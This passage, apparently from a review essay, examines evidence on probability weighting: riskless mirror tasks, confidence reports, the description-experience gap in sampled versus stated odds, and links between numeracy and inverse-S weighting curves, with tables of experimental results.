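|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension tables after all choices | 64% | 14 points | 24% |
| Comprehension table before each choice | 55% | 6 points | 11% |
| Prominent reminder that there is no risk | 56% | 8 points | 20% |
| Same display as the lotteries, no reminder | 60% | 4 points | 31% |
| Same display as the lotteries, with reminder | 53% | 2 points | 27% |

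The last two rows come from an experiment with 1,200 people that, like Oprea's, used identical displays for both kinds of task. They cover only the people who did the riskless tasks first. Across all five versions, people facing real lotteries took the safer option 74% to 78% of the time and showed a common-ratio effect of 10 to 17 points. Highlighting the absence of risk therefore weakened the patterns much more in the riskless tasks than in the lotteries.

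In the last version people still chose the smaller payment 27% of the time, but these mistakes no longer favoured the apparently safer option by much. Difficulty alone evidently doesn't produce risk aversion in plain choices. It could still produce an inverse-S in price lists, where scattered errors pull the average towards the middle of the list.

The comprehension tables also showed who had mistaken a riskless task for a lottery. In about 12% of the tables for riskless tasks, people listed more than one possible payment for an option. When they did, they took the "safer" option 71% of the time and showed a common-ratio effect of 23 points. In the other riskless tasks, the figures were 53% and 4 points, so most of the resemblance between riskless choices and lottery choices came from people who thought they were facing a lottery.

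These results also bear on Oprea's defence of his comprehension questions. The experimenters corrected people's errors in the practice questions on riskless tasks, but those who had made errors still went on to describe 27% of the riskless tasks as risky, compared with 5% for people who had made none. This suggests that some people remain confused after being corrected. Oprea's questions were different, so the result doesn't show how much confusion remained in his experiment.

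The two teams also disagree about careful participants. In the experiment with identical displays, people who answered every comprehension question correctly were slightly more risk averse with lotteries, taking the safer option 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. Oprea's careful participants showed weaker distortions. The different formats could explain both results, because careless answers exaggerate an inverse-S in a price list but make risk aversion look weaker in a choice between two options.

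Bernheim and colleagues asked some participants how they had decided. In the experiment with the prominent reminder, 82% said they had calculated in the riskless tasks, but only 48% said so for the lotteries. Those who calculated in the riskless tasks showed only weak patterns there, yet they took the safer option in 78% of the lottery tasks. Their caution about lotteries is therefore unlikely to come from an inability to multiply.

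If someone prices the riskless mirror correctly but prices the lottery differently, the difference could still come from a poor sense of likelihood. The correct mirror price shows that they could have calculated the lottery's average payout. It doesn't show that they did, or that they would stand by their price for the lottery after comparing it with the mirror.

The lottery patterns were also weaker among people who faced the lotteries after a block of riskless tasks with the same display. The share taking the safer option fell to 66%, and the common-ratio effect fell below one point. Bernheim and colleagues mention fatigue and confusion between the two kinds of task as possible reasons. Fatigue probably played some part, since mistakes in riskless tasks rose from 29% to 50% when those tasks came second. But practice in averaging payments may also have carried over to the lotteries. If the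 lottery choices reflected a considered attitude to risk, ten questions about averages should not have changed them.

### What people mean when they say they are unsure

People may have low confidence in a choice because they suspect a mistake, or because they have chosen a gamble and don't know whether they will win. To find out which was more common, Bernheim and colleagues had 600 new participants rate eight possible reasons for their doubts. Four of the reasons, such as not understanding the options or relying on a shortcut, implied that the choice might be improved. The other four, such as being almost indifferent or not knowing how an outcome would feel, did not.

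For lotteries, a reason that implied the choice could be improved received the top rating in 22% of cases, and a reason that didn't imply this received it in 87% (the figures exceed 100% because of ties). The most common top reason, in 50% of cases, was that people couldn't know for sure what they would get. For riskless tasks, reasons that implied the choice could be improved came top in 52% of cases. The same confidence score therefore seems to mean different things in different tasks.

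A further 349 people answered a more precise question about how certain they were that the option was their best decision, given their preferences and the available information. Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and their co-workers had used this question in earlier research, along with a check that people understood it. Reasons implying that the choice could be improved now ranked top in 38% of the lottery cases, and other reasons ranked top in 81%. Uncertainty about the payment was still the most common reason, at 45%.

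Enke and Graeber (2026) responded to these findings in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, before the March version of the study appeared. They argue that people who say they can't know what they will get may mean that not knowing makes it hard to decide. If so, these people have understood the question. Enke and Graeber's earlier work had linked this kind of doubt to flatter weighting curves, so the objection affected how they interpret their own results.

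They repeated the survey with 206 people, who made five choices each. The same reason came top in 49% of the choices that people had doubts about. People who gave this reason then answered a follow-up question about what they had meant. In 74% of the 303 cases where it was the top reason, they said that not knowing the payment made them unsure which lottery they preferred. The rest said only that they didn't know how much money they would get. In a reworded version with 100 other people, 80% chose the answer about how much they valued the option.

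Enke and Graeber also point out that the original list left out the most obvious reason for doubt, that people find it hard to work out which option they prefer. People also gave their reasons some time after choosing, when they may have forgotten them. In separate data on 948 choices between a lottery and a sure amount, people contradicted themselves more often when the lottery's possible payments were more spread out. This fits the idea that uncertain payments make decisions harder.

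The follow-up makes it hard to argue that most people misunderstood the question. But it offered only two answers, and one sounds more thoughtful than the other, so some people may have adopted an explanation that hadn't occurred to them before. One result in the March version favours the original interpretation. Bernheim and colleagues estimate that the uncertain payment was the main reason for people's doubts in 50% of cases when they took the lottery, but in only 26% when they took the sure amount. The decision is equally hard whichever option a person takes, so difficulty alone would not produce this gap unless people tend to gamble when they find a decision hard. Some people were probably reporting a difficult decision and others an uncertain payment.

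Neither team recommends low confidence as a general test for mistakes. Enke and Graeber write that they never meant it as one, and that people are often confident in wrong answers or doubtful about right ones. They also object to judging the measure by whether it flags risk aversion or the common-ratio effect, since economists don't agree that either is a mistake. In their own work, they have called a pattern a mistake when several kinds of evidence supported that conclusion. For impatience about money, for example, they relied on stated doubt, inconsistent answers, the same errors in tasks without delay, and stronger effects when the task was harder.

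Probability weighting may often reflect people's imperfect knowledge of their own preferences. Suppose two people are unsure whether to take a lottery. The first knows exactly how much they dislike risk but can't work out which option suits them, so a planner could improve their choice. The second isn't sure how much they dislike risk, so they make a sensible guess and choose accordingly. A planner who knew no more than this person could not do better. Both people would report doubt, but the first needs a calculation, while the second needs to find out more about what they want.

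Doubt is also an unreliable sign of insensitivity. When the sure amount changed by $2, people who doubted their lottery choices were somewhat more likely than confident people to change them, but in the riskless tasks people with doubts were less likely to change their choices. People who are almost indifferent to a lottery have good reason to be unsure and to switch when the terms improve, so a learner that treated their doubt as a sign of insensitivity would misjudge them.

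### Small chances of winning

Bernheim and colleagues studied small-stakes risk aversion and the common-ratio effect, neither of which is the same as an inverse-S curve. The difference matters most for small probabilities. The next table shows what the person with utility proportional to money and Prelec's function at α = 0.65 and β = 1 would do in Bernheim and colleagues' lottery tasks.

| Chance of $30 | Sure amounts offered | Value of the lottery to this person | Choice | Choice after both chances are cut to a fifth |
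|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 or $4 | $5.37 | Lottery | Riskier option |
| 20% | $5 or $7 | $7.68 | Lottery | Riskier option |
| 50% | $14 or $16 | $13.64 | Sure amount | Riskier option |
| 80% | $23 or $25 | $20.57 | Sure amount | Riskier option |
| 90% | $26 or $28 | $23.80 | Sure amount | Riskier option |

This person shows the common-ratio effect only when the original chance is 50% or higher. The experiment produced a similar pattern, with the largest effects at high probabilities and almost none at low ones. The lack of an effect at low probabilities is therefore not evidence against an inverse-S curve.

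The choices at 10% and 20% are more informative. The person in the table would take all of these lotteries, but most participants seem to have refused them. Bernheim and colleagues say the shares choosing the safer option were above 50%, and the overall figure of 74% makes many exceptions unlikely. If people had taken even half of the 10% and 20% lotteries, they would have had to choose the sure amount about 90% of the time in the other tasks to reach that figure.

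This doesn't rule out overweighting either, because the result depends on the utility function. With u(x) = x^0.67, close to the average in the meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues, the same decision weights would make the 10% lottery worth $2.30 and the 20% lottery worth $3.93. The person would then refuse three of the four offers despite giving small chances too much weight.

The 2026 experiments thus mainly provide evidence about caution when a gain is likely. They give good reason to doubt that this caution is an arithmetic error, but participants showed little attraction to long shots for any of the methods to explain. The most direct evidence on long shots comes from the reanalysis of Oprea's prices. Participants without comprehension errors typically priced a guaranteed 10% of $25 correctly but priced a 10% chance of $25 too high. Trouble with multiplication would not explain that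 difference, but misperceived likelihood or a taste for long shots could. The finding rests on a quarter of the sample, some of whom still gave incoherent prices.

A learner can at least check whether a high price for a long shot depends on how the question is asked. If someone says a ticket with a 5% chance of $100 is worth $13, the learner can offer them a choice between the ticket and $10. Taking the $10 would contradict the stated price, and the learner would then have no settled valuation to respect or correct.

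## What changes when people learn probabilities from experience?

Most evidence for the inverse-S curve comes from choices with stated probabilities. In daily life, people more often learn the odds by watching what happens. They then tend to choose as if small chances mattered less than when they are told the odds. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap. Small samples explain much of it, because they often leave out the rare outcome. Part of the gap seems to remain when people who learn from experience receive the same information as people who are told the odds, and a fixed attitude to risk cannot explain that part.

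### The sampling experiment

In 2004, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev gave people six choices between pairs of options. One group read the payoffs and their probabilities. The other group saw two unlabelled buttons. Each press showed one outcome, drawn at random from the option behind that button, but paid nothing. Participants could press the buttons as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) gives the results for four of the six choices.

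| Risky option | Sure alternative | Took the risk after reading the odds | Took the risk after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $32 | Win $3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning $4 | Win $3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing $32 | Lose $3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing $4 | Lose $3 | 72% | 44% |

The rare outcome is the $32 in the first and third rows, and the 20% chance of getting nothing in the other two. In every row, people who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than it did to readers. The reversal is clearest in the second row, where most readers took the sure $3 but nearly all the samplers gambled on the 80% chance of $4. The person with Prelec's curve at α = 0.65 would value that gamble at $2.74 and take the $3. The first row is weaker evidence about the curve, since readers split about evenly over the long shot.

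### What a small sample leaves out

Participants in the 2004 experiment typically drew about 15 times, or seven or eight times from each option if they split their draws evenly. Someone who draws seven times from the first option in the table has a 48% chance of never seeing the $32. Nobody had told participants which prizes were possible, so those who never saw the $32 did not know it existed.

If an outcome has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 5% outcome and ten draws, this is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A person would need 59 draws to bring the chance of missing the outcome below 5%.

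The samples are accurate on average. If the chance of winning is 5% and many people each draw ten times, 60% see no win, just under 32% see one, and the rest see more than one. The average frequency is 5% because the people who do see a win see it too often. But each person chooses using only their own sample. Suppose they choose between a sure $4 and a ticket that pays $100 if it wins. Anyone who cares only about the average payout and knows that the chance is 5% will take the ticket, which pays $5 on average. If they trust their ten draws instead, the 60% who saw no win will take the $4. As a group, they will seem to underweight the 5% chance, although none of them weights probabilities.

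Small samples can also hide an inverse-S curve that people have. Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, point out that pooling many samplers' choices gives the average of their decision weights. When the curve bends, that average differs from the weight of the average frequency. The person in the example pays $13 for a stated 5% chance of $100. If many people with this curve each drew ten times and applied it to the frequency they saw, they would pay about $7.90 on average, and most would pay nothing. An analyst who knew only that the true chance was 5% would underestimate how strongly these people weight small chances.

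### The size of the gap

Wulff and colleagues reanalysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. When participants could decide when to stop sampling, they drew a median of 20 times across the two options. In 36% of these cases they missed at least one possible outcome, and the frequencies they saw matched the true probabilities exactly in only 1%.

The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points when the researchers counted choices that favoured or avoided the rare outcome, and 13.4 points when they counted choices that agreed with cumulative prospect theory and its usual inverse-S curve. The results varied a lot, and on the first measure only 21 of 33 data sets showed a gap in the expected direction.

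Much of this variation comes from the kind of choice. The gap was about 20 points when one option was a sure amount, but about 7.5 points when both were risky. Two risky options may both include a rare outcome, so the effects of missing them can cancel out. But two studies supplied more than half of the choices between risky options, so this comparison depends heavily on their methods. In choices with a sure amount, the gap also grew as the rare outcome became rarer. Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference.

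Sampling error may not be the whole explanation, because the gap seems to persist even when people's samples are accurate. Wulff and colleagues looked at cases where the frequency people saw was within a tenth of the true probability, such as 9% to 11% for a 10% chance. Six problems had enough of these cases for a separate comparison, and the gap remained in five. But the six problems supplied only 690 choices, and people who obtain accurate samples may differ from those who stop early.

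To remove sampling error, experimenters have also made people draw more samples, controlled which outcomes came up, or given one group's observed frequencies to another group as stated probabilities. With these methods, the gap ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points and averaged 14.8. That is larger than the overall average of 9.7, but many of these experiments offered a sure amount, so the usual gap of 20 points for such choices is probably the fairer comparison. By that comparison, removing sampling error reduces the gap but does not eliminate it.

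### Giving both groups the same information

Aydogan and Gao removed sampling error by having people sample each lottery in full. They first measured the utility functions of 88 students with a method that works for any probability weighting curve. They then asked each student to choose between a lottery and a sure amount, for a series of lotteries. They set each sure amount so that the student would find the two options equally good if they did not overweight or underweight probabilities. Choosing the lottery therefore meant overweighting the chance of the better prize, and choosing the sure amount meant underweighting it.

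Each lottery was an urn of 20 balls with prizes attached. Half the students read what the urn contained. The others knew only the number of balls and had to draw every one, without putting any back, before choosing. Both groups therefore received complete information about the odds.

The students who drew the balls gave significantly less extra weight to rare outcomes. To describe the whole curve, Aydogan and Gao used the formula for shrunken log odds with a second parameter, δ, that sets the height:

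w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The average γ was 0.43 for students who read the contents and 0.61 for those who drew the balls, so the second group's curve was less flat. The average δ was 0.41 for the first group and 0.33 for the second. These values imply the following weights.

| Chance of the better prize | Weight after reading the contents | Weight after drawing every ball |
|---|---|---|
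| 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 18% | 12% |
| 50% | 29% | 25% |
| 80% | 42% | 44% |
| 95% | 59% | 67% |

Both groups were very pessimistic. At a 50% chance, 38 of the 45 readers and 36 of the 43 students who drew the balls underweighted the better prize. Drawing the balls seems to have reduced the students' insensitivity without much changing their pessimism. This fits the view that pessimism is closer to a settled attitude and insensitivity closer to a limitation in handling numbers. But the evidence is thin, because the 95% interval for the difference in γ includes zero and the inverse-S was still the most common shape among students who drew the balls, at 42% compared with 51% of the readers.

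The two groups may also have used different information, even though they received the same information. Students could take notes, and some wrote down every ball while others recorded only the amounts or wrote nothing. A student who forgot the single winning ball would underweight it because of memory rather than their attitude to risk.

Besides unrepresentative draws, sampling can differ from reading a percentage in three ways. The person may not know whether the draws are representative, may forget some of them, and has to judge likelihood from a series of events instead of a number. An experiment with 198 participants introduced these differences one at a time. Some people read percentages, and others turned over a complete deck of 40 cards while a record of the cards stayed on the screen. The two groups' probability-weighting curves were almost identical. Without the record, people gave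 small chances less weight than those who read percentages. Not telling people that the cards were the whole deck lowered the curve only slightly. Limiting people to 18 draws was the only change with a large effect by itself, and it mattered when the rare colour was underrepresented in the draws. The curve was still an inverse-S in every group without sampling error.

People who see every card and keep a record of them still overweight small chances, much as they do when they read "5%". This counts against the idea that the curve comes only from difficulty reading numerical probabilities. It doesn't show that people endorse the curve, because they still have to turn a record of 40 cards into a price, and they may settle for a figure near the middle whether they work from cards or percentages.

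Other researchers have found that sampling makes the curve flatter. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025), in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, describe two 2016 studies, one by Andreas Glöckner and co-workers and one by David Kellen and co-workers, that compared people's choices with the frequencies they had seen. In both studies, people overweighted rare outcomes whether they were told the probabilities or learned them by sampling, but more so after sampling. One proposed reason is cognitive noise, since people may have a less precise sense of likelihoods they have sampled, which would flatten the curve.

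These results are compatible with the 2004 experiment, because a person can overweight the outcomes they saw and still ignore one that never came up. But it remains unclear how experience affects the curve. Among the published analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 14 found that samplers overweighted rare outcomes and 12 found that they underweighted them. The analyses differ too much in method for this count to settle the question.

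How people weight an option's probabilities can also depend on the format of the option they compare it with. In two experiments, Tiede and colleagues compared choices between two described options, between two sampled options, and between one of each. The weighting curves for described and sampled options differed when both options in a choice came in the same format, but people weighted probabilities in the same way for both when they compared a described option with a sampled one. Tiede and colleagues suggest that people put both options into a common form to compare them. If so, a curve estimated from choices between sampled options may not apply when the same person compares a sampled option with a described one.

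### What people believe about the chances

If misperception caused the gap, people's judgments of the probabilities should differ between the two formats, and these differences should explain their choices. Camilleri and Newell (2009) tested both predictions in *The role of representation in experience-based choice*.

They built on a 2007 experiment by Daniel Gottlieb and co-workers, who had asked for probability judgments in two ways. When people gave a percentage, they were fairly accurate, whether they had read the probability or learned it by sampling. When they adjusted the density of a grid of squares to match the probability, they made small probabilities too large and large ones too small, much as a weighting curve does. Surprisingly, this distortion was stronger among people who had read the exact percentage than among those who had sampled. People can therefore report "5%" correctly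 and still have a poor sense of how much 5% is.

Camilleri and Newell gave 80 students eight choices. The students read the odds for half of them and learned the odds by sampling outcomes for the other half. An algorithm kept the sampled frequencies close to the true probabilities. The students judged the probabilities either before or after choosing, sometimes as a percentage and sometimes on a grid of 1,600 squares. On the grid, they again overestimated rare events more for described options than for sampled ones. They were also more likely to choose the option that prospect theory favours when they had read the odds, by an average of 14 percentage points across the eight problems, although the difference was significant in only two.

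The distorted judgments did not explain the choices, since the gap remained after Camilleri and Newell allowed for both those judgments and the remaining sampling error. This counts against a simple version of misperception, in which people misjudge a 5% chance and base their decision directly on that judgment. It is weaker evidence against misperception in general, because the sense of likelihood that guides a choice may differ from the one people express on a grid.

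Some people who sample may not use probabilities at all. They could average the payoffs they drew from each option and choose the option with the higher average, which Wulff and colleagues call the natural-mean heuristic. This would explain why, in their data, the typical person chose the option with the higher observed average 66% of the time after seeing every outcome and 89% of the time after missing one. People who read the odds chose the option with the higher expected payout only 55% of the time.

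Small samples exaggerate the gap between two options, which makes the choice easier and explains part of that difference. Where the samples matched the stated odds, the figures were much closer, at 69% and 63%. Still, someone who chooses by comparing averages will appear to weight probabilities linearly, whether or not they have considered and rejected other attitudes to risk.

Memory creates another problem for anyone estimating a curve from experience. Haines, Kvam and Turner (2023), in *Explaining the description-experience gap in risky decision-making*, object to the usual assumption that people's beliefs equal the frequencies they saw. In a common model of learning, the person moves a fixed part of the way from their current estimate towards each new result:

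new estimate = old estimate + A · (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Suppose two people start with an estimate of zero and move it a fifth of the way toward each result (A = 0.2). Each sees one win in ten draws. If the win comes last, the estimate ends at 20%. If it comes first, the nine losses that follow reduce the estimate to 2.7%. An analyst who assumes that both people believe 10% will conclude that the first overweights the chance of winning and the second underweights it.

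Haines and colleagues showed in simulations that learning from experience can bias estimates of probability weighting. They then fitted several models to data from 104 people who faced the same 114 gambles both as descriptions and through experience. Models of learning and memory captured behaviour that adjusting the weighting curve and the value of outcomes did not. Anyone interpreting such choices could therefore mistake a quirk of memory for an attitude to risk.

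However, late draws may matter because of when people choose to stop, not because they forget the early ones. Wulff and colleagues found that late draws predicted choices better than early ones only when people could decide when to stop. People who stop as soon as they see a striking outcome will have seen it recently, however good their memory is.

### When the information really is different

A person who has seen a few draws knows less than someone who knows the exact odds, and should often choose differently. Suppose that before sampling, the person considers every chance of winning from 0% to 100% equally likely. After k wins in n draws, Bayes' rule gives this estimate of the chance of winning next time:

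estimate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One win in 20 draws gives an estimate of 2/22, or 9.1%, and 19 wins give 90.9%. Both estimates are closer to 50% than the observed frequencies, 5% and 95%. This is the correct use of limited evidence, given that starting point.

The resulting estimates have the same features as a measured weighting curve. If an outcome has frequency f in n draws, its estimated probability is (nf + 1)/(n + 2), a line with slope n/(n + 2). On Abdellaoui and colleagues' indices, insensitivity is a = 2/(n + 2) and pessimism is b = 0. After eight draws, a is 0.20, almost the same as the 0.21 of the person who pays $13 for a stated 5% chance. A flat response that would count as an error when the probability is stated can therefore be sensible after a few draws.

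Knowing a probability exactly and learning about it from experience can justify opposite choices. Suppose someone can have either $8 or a ticket that may win $100, and cares only about the average payout. They should take the $8 if they know that the ticket's chance of winning is exactly 5%. But if they know only that it won once in 20 draws, they should take the ticket, which is worth $9.09 on that evidence. The same evidence leaves a 36% chance that the true probability of winning is above 10%.

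People choose differently when they have to infer the odds from a sample than when they are told the exact probabilities. To test this separately from the experience of sampling, an experimenter can show one group a written record of another group's draws. In two experiments that did this, switching from exact probabilities to written samples accounted for about a third of the gap between choices from exact probabilities and choices from experience, and switching from written to experienced samples accounted for the rest. When people worked from samples, their choices also followed the strength of the evidence more closely than when they read exact probabilities, and they more often chose the option that was better on average. Having to infer the odds can widen or narrow the gap, depending on which option the sample supports.

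*The Role of Prior Beliefs in Decisions from Experience* (Aydogan, 2017) models these choices in two stages. People first combine what they expected with what they saw to form a belief about the probability. They then apply a weighting curve to that belief. The first stage can explain why people overestimate infrequent outcomes even when they make no mistake. Only the second could express an attitude to risk, so a learner that models people's choices without the first stage will attribute the whole distortion to the second.

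Peters, Adamou and colleagues extend the argument to probability weighting in general in *What are we weighting for?* (2020). They describe it as a sign that the chooser is less certain about the world than the observer. The observer may know a probability in advance when the chooser has to estimate it from a series of events. The chooser can then have good reason to give rare events more weight than they have in the observer's model.

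This is persuasive for choices in ordinary life, but less so for an experiment that states the odds and draws the winning ball in front of the participants. For it to apply there, a person would have to distrust the stated 5% or treat it out of habit as a rough estimate. Habit is plausible, because most percentages people hear are estimates. The $13 price would then be reasonable as a general policy but a mistake for this ticket. A learner can test for distrust by letting the person inspect all 20 tickets before they name a price.

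People's expectations may depend more on experience than on what they are told. In *Adaptation Through Experience or Description?*, Frydman and Jin (2025) ran an experiment on efficient coding in which some participants received a description of the values they were likely to meet. Behaviour adapted to those values, as the theory predicts, but the description had no detectable effect. They suggest that experience quickly crowds out the description. If the same is true of probabilities, telling people that a lottery's odds are exact may do little to change a habit of treating odds as rough.

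Not knowing the odds can also affect how much a person wants to gamble. Aydogan and Gao cite a 2011 experiment by Mohammed Abdellaoui and co-workers in which samplers knew the possible prizes but not their exact probabilities. The samplers were more pessimistic than people who read the odds, and they overweighted small chances less. Many people dislike unknown odds, and some would defend that dislike on reflection. But this dislike is a different preference from pessimism about known odds, and a learner that measured the height of the curve from sampled choices would mix the two.

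### Choosing between the two formats

Suppose someone offers $13 for a ticket after reading that it has a 5% chance of winning $100, but $6 for an identical ticket after drawing all 20 possible results and finding one win. The learner then has good reason not to treat $13 as the person's settled valuation, just as it would if any two descriptions of the same lottery led to different offers.

The learner has no better reason to adopt the $6 price, given after the draws, than the price given for the stated 5%. The draws may have made the average payout easier to see, in which case $6 is closer to what the person wants. They may also have drawn attention to 19 losses in a row and made the person forget the hope that a long shot gives them, which they might still value. To find out, the learner can show the list of draws beside the stated 5%, explain that both describe the same ticket, and ask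 for one price. The person's reason for that price is better evidence than either of the first two answers. Repeated choices with feedback can also help by giving people a chance to reconsider.

If the person saw only ten draws and no win, the learner should supply the missing information before inferring their attitude to risk. The same applies outside the laboratory. A homeowner whose street has a 5% chance of flooding each year, independently of other years, has about a 60% chance of living there for ten years without seeing a flood. If the homeowner then turns down fairly priced insurance, a learner that uses the true risk to interpret this choice may conclude that they don't mind a rare disaster, when they may mind it very much but believe that the street doesn't flood.

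## Do people who are better with numbers weight probabilities less?

When people price lotteries, those who are better with numbers usually have steeper weighting curves. We would expect this if flatter curves came from trouble with probabilities or arithmetic, but not if they expressed a considered attitude to risk. The correlation is still weak evidence, because numerate people differ from others in many ways. The pattern also changes when people choose between lotteries instead of pricing them.

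### How researchers measure numeracy

Numeracy tests are short quizzes about probability and arithmetic. In one easy question, people pick the greatest of three chances of falling ill: one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand. In another, they convert a chance of 20 in 100 into a percentage. Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring Risk Literacy*, introduced the Berlin Numeracy Test, which many later studies use. Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin (2019), in *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory*, gave a four-question version to 346 people in the United States. Of these, 130 got every question wrong and only eight got them all right.

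Other tasks measure people's intuitive sense of quantity, for example by asking them to judge at a glance which of two sets has more dots, or to match written numbers to the sizes they stand for. Someone can do well on one kind of task and badly on another, so researchers can test which ability goes with a flatter curve.

### Which abilities go with a flatter curve

Andrea Patalano, Hilary Barth and two former students made such a comparison in 2015. *Barth, Patalano Co-Author Paper on How Numeracy Affects Risky Decision Making* (Wills, 2016), a university news report, quotes Barth as saying that "the higher a person's numeracy score, the less distortion". This held for amounts of money as well as probabilities, which suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to risk. The team found no link between distortion and the ability to compare quantities at a glance. That counts against the idea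 that a coarse basic sense of quantity causes the curve, though people who are good at comparing numbers of dots may still be poor at judging likelihoods.

How accurately people connect written numbers with sizes may matter more. Petrova, Traczyk and Garcia-Retamero (2019), in *What shapes the probability weighting function*, tested 467 people and found straighter probability weighting curves among those who did this more accurately, as misperception would produce.

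Choi, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Probability Weighting and Cognitive Ability*, studied thinking ability more generally. Their sample of native-born South Koreans and North Korean refugees had an unusually wide range of cognitive scores. People with lower scores were less sensitive to probability, especially towards the bottom of the range. The two groups also grew up under very different economic systems, which might explain some of this link. Choi and colleagues report that the link survived their checks for other explanations, but those checks can't rule out every alternative.

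A second experiment, in the published version by Choi and colleagues (2022), avoids much of this problem by varying how long each person had to decide. Under time pressure, people responded less to differences between middling probabilities and too strongly to probabilities near 0 and 1. Time pressure should not change a person's considered attitude to risk, so this experiment is better evidence that limited thinking flattens the curve than the comparison of scores is. However, hurried people may also answer more carelessly.

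The evidence about height is less consistent. The 2018 version also found a link between cognitive ability and optimism. But Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, pooled 62 estimates from 30 studies and found no credible link between ability and risk aversion. Risk aversion also depends on the utility function, so this result doesn't settle how ability relates to pessimism, but it does give a learner reason not to treat caution as a sign of poor thinking.

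### Choices show a different pattern

Millroth and colleagues gave participants 16 hypothetical choices based on those Kahneman and Tversky used to motivate prospect theory in 1979. One pair tests for the common-ratio effect. People first choose between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The table shows how many people took the safer option first and the riskier one second, and the average for all six effects that prospect theory explains by probability weighting.

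| Correct answers on the numeracy test | Common-ratio effect | Average of six weighting effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 38% |
| 1 | 41% | 47% |
| 2 | 44% | 51% |
| 3 | 44% | 52% |
| 4 | 75% | 73% |

The most numerate people showed these effects most often. The last row covers only eight people, but a larger comparison, which adds 1,287 people who each answered a single problem, had a similar result. The 37 top scorers in the combined sample were the only group whose majority choices clearly matched the 1979 results in all four pairs that tested the appeal of certainty.

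The less numerate may not have weighted probabilities evenly. Millroth and colleagues think many of them simply avoided the worst outcome, or chose the option that made it less likely. In the example, someone following that rule chooses the $3,000 option both times, because a 75% chance of nothing is better than an 80% chance. Those choices are consistent with expected utility, but the person may have paid little attention to the size of the prizes.

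A learner that fitted a weighting curve to these choices could easily find pessimism. If utility is proportional to money, the convex function w(p) = p² produces both choices. It values the 80% chance of $4,000 at $2,560, the 20% chance at $160 and the 25% chance of $3,000 at $187.50. The same people might produce a flat curve when they price lotteries, since a rule for choosing between two options doesn't supply a price. Most of the studies that link low numeracy to stronger weighting used valuations, so their results may not carry over to choices.

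### Feeling like an expert

People's beliefs about their own knowledge also predict the curve, even when that knowledge is useless. In *Ignorance illusion in decisions under risk*, Baars and Goedde-Menke (2022) asked 297 German students to price chances of winning 100 units of experimental money, worth €10. The chances came from a ticket lottery, roulette and the dice game craps, which few Germans play. For example, a 5% chance could be drawing one of five winning tickets out of 100, a roulette bet on two neighbouring numbers, or an 11 on the first throw in craps. The instructions always stated the probability, so knowing the game gave no advantage.

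Before pricing the bets, the students rated their own expertise in each game from 1 to 7. Baars and Goedde-Menke counted ratings of 4 or more as expert, which covered 12% of the cases in their final sample. These are the median prices:

| Chance of winning 100 units | Self-rated non-experts | Self-rated experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 3 |
| 5% | 10 | 6 |
| 10% | 12 | 11 |
| 40% | 40 | 40 |
| 90% | 85 | 90 |
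| 95% | 90 | 95 |
| 99% | 96 | 99 |

The groups' weighting curves differ in flatness but hardly in height. If utility is proportional to money, a straight line fitted to these medians gives an insensitivity index of 0.09 for the non-experts and 0.01 for the experts. The pessimism index is about 0.01 for the non-experts and −0.01 for the experts. The differences are also statistically much clearer at high probabilities than at low ones.

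A given student's curve tended to be slightly straighter for games in which they felt more expert. A rise of one standard deviation in a student's own ratings went with an increase of 0.026 in Prelec's α, while the two groups differed by about 0.15. So stable differences between people probably explain much of the group gap. The results were similar when Baars and Goedde-Menke allowed for average differences between the games, such as craps bets being harder to picture than lottery tickets.

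In a second experiment with 101 people, all the bets came from roulette. Some participants read that expertise made no difference to the outcome and that non-experts could decide just as well. Without this message, α was 0.92 for self-rated experts and 0.81 for the others; with it, α was 0.83 and 0.84. The gap closed mainly because the experts' curves were flatter with the message. Their median price for a 5% chance was 8 units, compared with 5 without it.

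This result suggests that better information does not always straighten the curve. The message was true, but the experts who read it moved further from the average payout. Perhaps it shook their confidence, and they fell back on prices nearer the middle. Only 91 people across three groups gave usable answers, so the size of the change is uncertain. But a fixed attitude to risk would not explain the change, because the odds and prizes were the same throughout.

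### Other explanations for the correlation

Less numerate people may simply make more random errors, which can bend an average curve even if nobody weights probabilities, as in the dispute over Oprea's mirrors. If a share e of prices are random between zero and the full prize, the average decision weight is:

w(p) = (1 − e)p + e/2

If a share e of answers is random, insensitivity equals e and pessimism is zero on the indices that Abdellaoui and colleagues use. If 10% of answers are random in a numerate group and 30% in a less numerate one, the second group will seem three times as insensitive, even though most people in both groups priced every lottery at its average payout. Asking each question twice would help show how much of a difference in insensitivity comes from unreliable answers.

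Errors can also look like a difference in the height of the probability weighting curve. Suppose a cautious person would take the sure amount in seven out of ten questions. Someone equally cautious who answers at random will take it in about five, and will look bolder. With a different set of questions, the same errors could make that person look more cautious. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that biases of this kind explain the apparent links between cognitive ability and risk aversion.

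Less numerate people may also want different things. Numeracy tends to go with education and income, and people with few savings have reason to avoid a bad outcome. This could explain a lower curve, or a more curved utility function, without any mistake on their part. It explains a flatter curve less well, because a need for security is no reason to pay $13 for a 5% chance of $100. Someone with few other ways to get a large sum might still value that chance for the hope it offers.

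Researchers can compare people with similar incomes and schooling, but they have to choose what to measure, and different comparisons have led to different conclusions. Dimmock and colleagues, for example, found evidence that the way people weight probabilities reflects their preferences rather than misperception.

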